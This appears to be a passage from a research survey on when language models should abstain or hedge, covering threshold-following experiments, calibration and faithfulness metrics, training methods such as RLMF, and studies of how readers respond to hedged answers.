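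An adjustable threshold is only useful if the score can separate good answers from bad ones at the chosen level. On 200 trivia questions, the selector built by Terven and colleagues answered 45.7% at a threshold of 60%, 18.8% at 85% and 1.3% at 95%. The recalibrated P(True) filter answered 46.5%, 0.5% and none at the same thresholds.

The amount of extra computation depends on the score. Semantic entropy requires the model to answer the same question several times, whereas P(True) and the learned selector each add one scoring step. A linear probe adds almost no computation, but running it requires access to the network's activations, which most outside users of a commercial model don't have.

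Reinforcement learning for abstention and a separate filter both need questions with known answers. The filter also needs a separate set for recalibration, and a new one when the model changes. In the TAPS experiments, training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals worse, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, but probes refitted to the trained model degraded much less.

A change of subject can cause problems for trained models as well as filters. All four reinforcement learning variants did worse than the selector on NQ-Open, and R-Tuning transferred poorly to school maths. The TAPS results provide little evidence about this risk, because the team trained and tested each probe on questions from the same dataset. A filter is easier to repair, though, because a developer with a few hundred graded questions from the new subject can refit two numbers without retraining the model.

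All these experiments used short answers, which a system can release or withhold whole. For longer replies, *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes a method Mohri and Hashimoto developed that removes individual doubtful claims so that the rest is factual with a guaranteed probability.

### Shipping the check with the model

Training a model and filtering its output overlap, because the selector that does the filtering is also trained. It is an adapter for the same Qwen3-14B that writes the answers, so a developer could publish the adapter, the two recalibration numbers and a default threshold along with the model's weights. The model would answer with the adapter switched off and judge the answer with it switched on. A linear probe is even smaller than the adapter, with one number for each activation it reads. RLCR trains the model to state a confidence as part of its reply, which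 leaves only the threshold outside the model.

A developer could test such a package before release like any other trained behaviour. Unlike other trained behaviours, though, the check works only if someone runs it. A person who downloads the weights can skip it and will then get every answer, including the wrong ones, in the model's usual confident tone. Training the model to say "I don't know" in its replies avoids that weakness, but it also fixes how cautious the model is.

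## Do models follow a stated tolerance for error?

A model trained to one level of caution can't suit both a quiz player, who loses nothing by guessing, and someone checking a drug dose. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues note that the rules give only this ranking, which is compatible with any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 100%. They therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule along with the question. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do when they know an exam's marking scheme.

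### What compliance requires

Moon calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right exceeds the stated threshold. This is useful only if the model treats abstaining as a possible reply, it compares the threshold with a probability of being right, and that probability is informative.

An evaluator can't observe the model's own probability, but can ask the same questions at several thresholds. If the stated threshold doesn't change what the model believes, raising it should never make the model answer more questions, and the model should still decline at 90% any question it declined at 50%. A model that breaks either rule isn't following the threshold. Keeping both rules is weak evidence of compliance, because a model that answers everything at every threshold also keeps them. Moon therefore recommends that evaluators report the abstention rate,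 how the model's decision on each question changes with the threshold, and how well the model chooses which questions to answer, compared with another signal used to select the same number of questions. Evaluators should also state how they recognised abstentions.

### Stronger models respond, but not accurately

In February 2026, Kalai's team asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without a scoring rule and then with one. For a 75% threshold, the team told each model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and said that an abstention would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. For a penalty of zero, the team told each model never to abstain.

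The researchers ran each model with and without their two-answer check, which has the model abstain when its two answers disagree. When the rule forbade abstaining, the model picked the better of the two. The table shows GPT-5's average score per question.

| Scoring | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| No rule stated, no penalty (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| No rule stated, penalty of 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
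| Rule stated, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Rule stated, penalty of 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Judging by the first two rows, the check cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. The gain at zero penalty came from choosing between two answers, not from abstaining. A penalty also favours the check when the model isn't told about the penalty, as the second row shows. The open rubric lets one system abstain when the penalty for errors is high and guess when it is low.

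All four models abstained more as the threshold t rose. But without the check, at penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below a model that always abstains. The gain over always abstaining is Moon's coverage × (accuracy when answering − t), divided by 1 − t. Gemini's score of −1.50 at a penalty of 9, where t is 90%, therefore means that its accuracy when answering was at most 75%, and lower if it abstained on some questions.

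| Model | Score at t = 75% | Highest possible accuracy when answering | Score at t = 90% | Highest possible accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | 74% | −1.50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | 67% | −1.34 | 77% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | 71% | −1.19 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | 70% | −1.01 | 80% |

Mistakes in the answer key explain little of this. If 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty and each caused a right answer to be marked wrong, the score would fall by 0.12 points at a penalty of 3 and by 0.30 at a penalty of 9. Only Gemini's score at the lower penalty is close enough to zero for a drop of that size to matter.

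GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction in the last phase of the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. They gave it the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions at thresholds from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10. They told it to silently estimate how likely it was to be right, then either answer or abstain by choosing to ask an all-knowing model for advice. As the threshold rose, GPT-4o abstained more often and its remaining answers became more accurate. The threshold and GPT-4o's confidence, measured beforehand, had about equally large effects on whether it abstained.

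A compliant model with 80% confidence would be undecided at a threshold of 80%. GPT-4o was undecided at a threshold of roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in per cent. That gives 46% for a confidence of 80%, and 10% for a confidence of 60%. As Moon points out, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. The offer of perfect advice may have encouraged this, because it makes abstaining sound free. The multiplier would be 1 in a compliant model. It was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B.

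### Wording can outweigh the stakes

Moon separated the offer of abstention from the threshold. The study, from November 2026, covered the four small open models whose overconfidence Moon measured (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). It tested each model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation and as released, making 12 versions in all. Moon asked 500 short factual questions using Kalai's rule, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives abstention rates for these models and two larger ones.

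| Model | Extra line | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| | Yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| | Yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered it by 5.5 points, although under the rule abstention should rise with the threshold. On 40% of questions, the released OLMo 3 declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one. Random variation in its decisions could explain some of these reversals.

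An abstention rate above 90% can't rise much. It could also come from models that consistently assign almost all their answers less than a 50% chance of being right. The abstention rates of Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 could have risen much further, but raising the threshold barely changed them either.

Other wording changes had larger effects than the threshold. With the threshold at 75% and without the extra line, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A request to keep the reply short produced a rate of 9%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%. Since the request for a short reply lowered abstention, the "I abstain" line probably works by naming abstention as an option rather than by restricting the form of the reply.

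Larger models are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on less than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran's team had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They then used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate, so Gemma's results show what it can do with a favourable prompt.

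Some models barely change how often they abstain, even when the penalty for a wrong answer is extreme. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. Their test, RiskEval, used school maths, graduate-level science from GPQA Diamond and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% certain, yet abstention rates stayed almost flat as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference. RiskEval's prompt gives only the penalty, so a model has to work out the confidence threshold for itself.

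Rewards for abstaining can have more effect than penalties for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. The model declined 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 barely changed this share (47%), whereas raising the reward for abstaining to 40 increased it to 78%. Abstaining then earned 40 times as much as a right answer, so the best policy was never to answer, but the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

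In Kalai's wording, the threshold is the reward for abstaining, and raising it hardly affected Moon's models. Moon's explanation is that the presence of a reward matters more than its size. GPT-5 mini's response to a reward of 40 suggests that size can matter too, if the reward is large enough.

### Failing to apply a known probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it cannot estimate how likely its answer is to be right. To test this, Moon supplied the probability. On 50 questions, each model was given its own earlier answer, a stated probability that this answer was correct (70%, for example), and the scoring rule. It then had to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

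Moon measured how far the chance of giving the answer fell between those two thresholds for probabilities of 60–85%, where the correct decision changes. Moon then subtracted the same fall for probabilities of 20%, 40% and 95%, where the correct decision doesn't change. A model that applies the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

A gradual response would also score well below 1, so Moon estimated the probability at which each model switched to giving its answer. The released OLMo 3 switched at 55%, 64% and 68% for stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. It relied almost entirely on the supplied probability, so its errors seem to come from how it applies the threshold. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability, which makes their results harder to interpret.

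Removing the question and answer, leaving only the numbers, raised the average score to 0.18. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 even with the question included. But the higher threshold raised its abstention rate by only 3 points on ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line. It could apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt without doing so for its own answers.

Wang's team had a program apply the threshold to the confidence each model stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but all ten still did worse than if they had always abstained. GPT-5-mini's score relative to always abstaining rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on the scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The models' stated confidence was much too high, and GPT-5-mini's expected calibration error was 0.58. Much of the gain came from withholding answers,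 and the program withheld about three-quarters of GPT-5-mini's.

The GPQA Diamond results are better evidence that models leave useful information unused. GPT-5-mini's calibration error there was only 0.09, and applying the threshold to its stated confidence raised its average score across all penalties from 0.25 to 0.32.

### More abstention or better-chosen abstention

To check whether a model declines the right questions, Zong's team made it give its best guess after every abstention. They then subtracted its over-abstention rate (the share of would-be correct answers it had declined) from its abstention recall (the share of would-be errors it had declined). The result is 1 if the model declines exactly the questions it would get wrong, and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to correctness.

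I-CALM, the method they tested, changes only the prompt. The new prompt includes a request for a confidence with each answer, the payoffs of 1, −1 and 0.4, and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table compares I-CALM with two alternatives on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. One alternative gives the model permission to say "I don't know", and the other applies a cut-off to its stated confidence. The researchers set the cut-off so that the model answered as many questions as it did with I-CALM.

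| Model | Method | Answered | Wrong among answered | Quality of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.35 |
| | Confidence cut-off | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.48 |
| | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.31 |
| | Confidence cut-off | 70.6% | 33.0% | 0.33 |
| | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.38 |
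| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" allowed | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.01 |
| | Confidence cut-off | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.28 |
| | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.49 |

When Llama was allowed to say "I don't know", it declined to answer almost every question. With I-CALM, it kept answering and made much better choices. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved on the confidence cut-off by 28.7% on average, but most of that gain comes from Llama. With GPT-5 mini, I-CALM did about 8% worse.

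Asking a model for its confidence seems to keep it from abstaining indiscriminately. Without that request, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of questions and the quality of its choices fell to 0.30. Removing the payoffs raised the share it answered to 76%, and removing the principles raised it to 68%, but both changes also made its choices worse.

Models can get better at choosing when to answer without following the stated tolerance. Under I-CALM's payoffs, abstaining earns 0.4, and answering earns more than that only if the answer is more than 70% likely to be right. None of the three models reached 70% accuracy on the questions it answered with I-CALM, so each would have earned more by always abstaining.

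Moon's small models chose reasonably well which questions to answer, but they answered about as many at a threshold of 50% as at 90%. With the "I abstain" line, they answered 7–9% of questions and got 81–84% of those right. Using P(True) to choose the same number of questions brought no clear improvement.

### Enforcing the threshold from outside

A filter guarantees that coverage never rises as the threshold rises. Moon added a filter based on recalibrated P(True) to each of the 12 versions. The next table compares this filter with the "I abstain" line. The gain is the average score minus the score for always abstaining, on Kalai's scale, where an abstention earns t.

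| Threshold | Method | Answered | Right among answered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | +0.025 |
| | Filter | 46% | 71% | +0.092 |
| 75% | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | +0.008 |
| | Filter | 17% | 82% | +0.012 |
| 90% | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| | Filter | 4% | 89% | +0.001 |

The filter was clearly better at 50%, mostly because it answered more questions. At 75%, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Perfect selection would have gained 0.237, 0.119 and 0.047 at the three thresholds, so the filter missed most of the possible gain.

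In these results, the filter was recalibrated on labelled questions from the same datasets it was tested on. When Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA and tested it on PopQA, it answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 75%. It scored lower than always abstaining would, and 0.071 lower than the "I abstain" line. With the datasets swapped, the filter was too cautious instead, but it still beat the line by 0.104 at a threshold of 50%. Moving a filter from easier questions to harder ones is therefore riskier than the reverse.

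### Training a model to read the threshold

Moon also trained the released OLMo 3 to follow thresholds. The training data contained 2,276 TriviaQA questions, each with Kalai's rule at 50% and at 90%. The target reply was an answer if the recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. In further examples, which had either no rule or an instruction never to abstain, the target was always an answer.

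The model was trained on two thresholds, 50% and 90%. Averaged over three training runs, it answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold and none at the 90% threshold. At two thresholds it had not seen in training, 75% and 30%, it answered 1% and 17% of questions. It should have answered more questions at 30% than at 50%, because a lower threshold tolerates more errors.

This caution disappeared when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question. Coverage at 75% rose from 1% to 93–94%. The same line had raised the untrained model's coverage from 38% to 97%, so training had not fixed that weakness.

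In a further run with four thresholds instead of two, the model answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost never reversed a decision. At thresholds of 40% and 60%, which were not in its training data, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, but at 75% it did not. The request for a short reply again raised its coverage to 93%. This was a single run with 50% more training examples, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement.

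The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B than on OLMo 3. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, it raised the score from −0.054 to +0.088, where always abstaining would score zero. This result also comes from one run, but it shows that other models need not fail as OLMo 3 did.

### Why the results differ

Kalai's four models and Moon's 12 were given the same rule, so greater capability probably explains part of the difference between them. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, none of the four released small models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini belong to the same families as two of Kalai's models and hardly adjusted their behaviour in RiskEval. There they had to work out the threshold from a penalty, and many of the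 questions required reasoning rather than recall. Testing the same models with both wordings on the same questions would show which difference matters.

How a prompt divides the task may also matter. Kumaran's prompt asked for a probability before the decision. Moon cites work by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues in which models decided better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score as separate steps.

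A good score doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points above always abstaining at a threshold of 75%, but its abstention rate was 40% at a threshold of 50% and 37% at 90%. It answered accurately enough to score well even though its abstention rate hardly changed. A model can also score poorly without ignoring the threshold. Kalai's four models may have compared the threshold with their estimated probability of being correct, as the rule requires, but their estimates may have been far too high. Recalibration could help a model with that fault, but not one that ignores the threshold.

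## Can a hedge convey how sure the model is, and do readers take it that way?

A scoring rule in the prompt helps only if users can say beforehand how many errors they will accept, whereas a hedge lets them decide when they read the answer. If a model adds that it is about 60% sure, a quiz player can use the answer anyway, and someone checking a drug dose can check the dose elsewhere. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor reading a model's diagnosis. A diagnosis stated without any doubt may lead the doctor to treat the wrong condition, while an abstention names no conditions. A reply that puts condition A at 60% and mentions B and C as alternatives gives the doctor conditions to consider and a reason to run more tests.

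Right-or-wrong benchmarks give no credit for such a hedge or, as Kalai and colleagues add, for leaving out a doubtful detail.

### Three things a hedge should match

Suppose a model outputs that the capital of Toledo District is "probably Punta Gorda". It gives the same answer in 14 of 20 fresh attempts, and its developer uses "probably" to mean 70%. The word is faithful because it matches the model's own confidence. But if only half of the answers the model gives with this much confidence are right, the word isn't calibrated. And if readers take "probably" to mean 80%, they will think the model is more confident than it is.

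Replacing "probably" with "70%" would correct the misunderstanding but leave the answer overconfident, while "50%" would make it calibrated but no longer faithful. Faithfulness also doesn't rule out consistent mistakes. If all 20 attempts had produced Belmopan, a flat "It's Belmopan" would be perfectly faithful even though it was wrong.

Readers mostly need a model's wording to match how often it is right. Faithfulness is still worth measuring, because it shows whether that wording reflects the uncertainty in the model's probabilities.

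### Do models' words follow their confidence?

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, using only maths questions. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, describes the result as somewhat calibrated, but warns that such statements may not reflect a model's real uncertainty without specific training. Models that are simply asked for their confidence tend to give high figures. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models rated their confidence in their own explanations at 94% on average, regardless of how good the explanations were.

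Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined a score for faithfulness. A judge model estimates how likely each claim would seem to someone who had only the wording to go on, which gives the claim's decisiveness. The model's confidence is the share of 20 fresh answers that don't contradict the claim. The faithfulness of a reply is then

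1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

over its claims. To compare models, the researchers average this score over ten equal ranges of confidence, from 0 to 100%. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

Five GPT and Gemini models answered two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, they never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking the models to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on one set, but adding worked examples to the request lowered it to 0.53. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and left inconsistent ones unhedged.

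Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of four simple requests for each dataset. The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions that described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. The table shows the results on PopQA, including those for a version of the instructions without the description of self-awareness.

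| Model | Simple request | Hedging instructions only | Full MetaFaith instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedging instructions account for at least half of the gain in every model. A model that sounded 50% sure of every claim would be off by 25 percentage points on average, and so would score 0.75. None of the models in the table did better than that, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model hedges the right claims.

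The MetaFaith experiments also tested methods that aim to match confidence to accuracy. Two of them cut faithfulness to between 0.10 and 0.29, which the researchers took as evidence that this aim can conflict with matching wording to confidence. But if answers occur at every level of confidence, even the worst wording scores at least 0.2. The lowest scores may therefore reflect a lack of answers at some confidence levels rather than bad hedging.

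A model might use hedges consistently in a way that differs from ordinary English. Liu and Cohan tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated each model's average confidence when it used a given phrase, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets.

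The order of the phrases, from least to most confident, seemed more stable. For Qwen3-32B, the orders on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.88. But that correlation included "no hedge" as one of the phrases, and without it the correlation fell to 0.27. So whether the model hedged was a much more consistent sign of its confidence than which hedge it used.

Whether a model hedges can depend on what the user seems to want. Okumura gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, figures on companies' use of AI that showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. The models withheld a causal judgement in 92–100% of trials when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7–18% when it asked for practical advice. Asking them to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71–100% of cases, although that request also hinted at what was wrong. *Consistent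 but Miscalibrated* cites a similar problem in which models explain probabilities less often when a situation is severe or the user sounds anxious, which may be when the explanation matters most.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers with hedges that match the models' confidence. It chooses the hedges using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

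In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence. Most of the reward depends on how closely these numbers match the agreement among sampled replies, how accurate the answers are, and how well confidence matches accuracy. The method, called RLMF, also has the model predict how faithful its numbers are.

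Suppose a reply has four sentences and three of the numbers are close to the sampled confidence, so its actual faithfulness is 0.75. If the model predicts a faithfulness of F, its self-assessment score is

Z = 1 − (F − 0.75)².

When a reply is more faithful than its group's average, the algorithm multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If the correct value is 0.75, predicting 0.75 doubles that part, while predicting 0.25 multiplies it by 1.75. After training, a separate model rewrites the numbers as hedges that suit the audience.

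The team trained models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets, using a revised version of the faithfulness score.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith instructions | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
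| Reinforcement learning without self-assessment (numbers) | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF (numbers) | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF (rewritten as words) | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

With MetaFaith instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, so the small trained models were more faithful than these much stronger models. Faithfulness improved at both low and high confidence, which adding the same hedge to every answer could not achieve. The self-assessment step made a large difference for Qwen but a small one for Llama. The results for hedges in words also depend on the rewriting model, so a developer who released only the trained weights would get numbers rather than natural hedges.

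### One doubtful claim in a longer answer

A single confidence level for a whole paragraph doesn't tell readers which part to check. Consider this biography of an invented scientist: "Mara Lindqvist was a chemist. She worked at Uppsala University. She was born in 1912." Suppose the model is 95% confident in each of the first two claims and 60% confident in the third, with the other 40% on 1921 as her birth year. The table shows how sure four versions of the biography sound and how faithful they are.

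| Version | Chemist | Uppsala | Born in 1912 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim stated flatly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |
| "Some of this may be wrong" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Hedge on the year only | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0.97 |
| Year left out | 100% | 100% | – | 0.95 |

The general warning makes two solid claims sound doubtful and still leaves the year sounding too certain. Hedging only the year is the most faithful option, but omitting the year scores almost as well because the formula counts only the claims the model makes.

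Band and colleagues use a reward that takes account of missing information. A reader sees the text, then forecasts the answer to a related question, such as when Lindqvist was born. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. If the model's percentages are correct, a reader who follows the hedge gives 1912 a probability of 60% and 1921 a probability of 40%. The average reward is then

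0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67.

If the flat version leads the reader to give 99% to 1912 and 1% to 1921, the average reward is −1.85. If the year is omitted and the reader considers 50 years equally likely, it is −3.91. Both averages are lower than the hedge's. A flat claim can also be worse than omitting the year, because a reader who gave 1912 a probability of 100% would have an average reward of minus infinity.

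Damani's team saw the trick of giving an invalid answer with 0% confidence when using the logarithmic score. That trick fails here because the reward depends on the probability of the right answer, regardless of which answers the text mentions.

Band's team trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

1. The model writes many paragraphs in reply to the same request. Another model merges them into one paragraph, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appears. The team fine-tunes Llama on these merged paragraphs.
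2. The model writes new paragraphs on topics from TriviaQA questions. A simulated reader lists the possible answers in each paragraph and gives each a probability. Reinforcement learning then rewards paragraphs that lead to good forecasts.

People who read the trained model's paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts, with about the same or better accuracy, than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to be factually correct. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment measured what the text conveyed rather than how people normally combine it with their own knowledge. With simulated readers, the improvement in calibration carried over to science and biomedical questions.

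The training also improved claim-by-claim calibration in biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not practised. Accuracy rose too, but the researchers attribute this partly to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. Individual hedges could still mislead. For example, the model wrote that it was uncertain whether the racing car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he is South African.

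A related method, LACIE, trains models on preference pairs from a game between a speaker and a listener. Wen and colleagues report that models trained this way also began to abstain.

### What readers do with a hedge

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities.

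Readers who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse than the models' own probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50–63% of them right, so readers may have overestimated accuracy more than they would on easier questions.

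In a second experiment, the team prompted the models to write explanations with low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate and they were better at spotting wrong answers. So readers can use an accurate hedge, but in this experiment the researchers chose how confident the model should sound.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied what people do after reading a hedge. They gave 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI help, and the others saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right on half the questions. In one group, half the answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but". All participants could consult other sources.

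Participants who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than those who saw no hedges. The researchers attribute the improvement in accuracy to participants accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

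The hedges in this experiment were unrelated to whether the answers were right, so their benefit came from making people generally more cautious about an unreliable system. Suppose a hedge makes people check the answer themselves, and they are right 70% of the time when they do. Such a hedge helps if the system is right on 50% of questions but does harm if it is right on 90%. As models become more accurate, hedges need to be attached to the doubtful answers to remain useful.

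### Objections to hedging

Some critics object that people interpret the same phrase differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it.

| Introduction to the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
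| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The order makes sense, but "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean nearly the same thing and got quite different results. The published percentages go up in steps of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between those two may come from only four people. A larger concern is that people almost always rejected answers that began with "I'm not sure". For many readers, hedging an answer this way may have the same effect as not giving one.

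Developers can use survey data to choose hedging phrases. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) released a large collection of hedges with the confidence levels people assigned to them. But individual readers may still not understand a phrase as intended, and the use of hedges varies between cultures. Percentages are more precise, but Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret numerical uncertainty. Giving both a phrase and a number may help.

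Another objection is that models will learn to hedge everything. If every answer carries a warning, or the same "60%", readers can't tell which ones to check. The usual faithfulness score is a poor safeguard, since it gives 0.75 to a model that always sounds 50% sure. Developers can detect blanket hedging by checking whether hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Band's reward discourages it directly, because vague warnings lead to poor forecasts.

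The third objection is that people prefer confident answers, so hedging could make a product less popular and earn lower ratings in training. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's replies to those produced by simply asking for hedges 83% of the time. Judges also strongly preferred RLMF's hedges to those from the earlier fine-tuning method. But both studies compared two ways of hedging, so they don't show whether people would choose a hedged answer over an unhedged one. Preference would be an unreliable guide in any case. In Kim's study, first-person hedges lowered participants' confidence in the system but helped them get more questions right, so a developer who measured only trust would have rejected the more helpful version.

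## How do developers test for this before release, and how do current models score?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, including when they are unsure. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Under Anthropic's constitution from January 2026, Claude should be calibrated, acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when it matters, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

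Neither document gives numbers that would set the thresholds for hedging and abstaining. Suppose the five outcomes in OpenAI's ranking were worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −1.6 points. A model would then do best by answering without hedging when it was more than 75% likely to be right, hedging between 56% and 75%, and abstaining below 56%.

Checking a model against these standards would require scoring its hedges as well as its answers, but most published tests count only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

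### Tests of factual recall

SimpleQA tests how well a model recalls isolated facts and whether it declines to answer when it can't recall them. In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version with 1,000 of the original questions. Neither test covers long answers, false premises or questions with missing details. The questions and answers are public, so they may end up in a model's training data.

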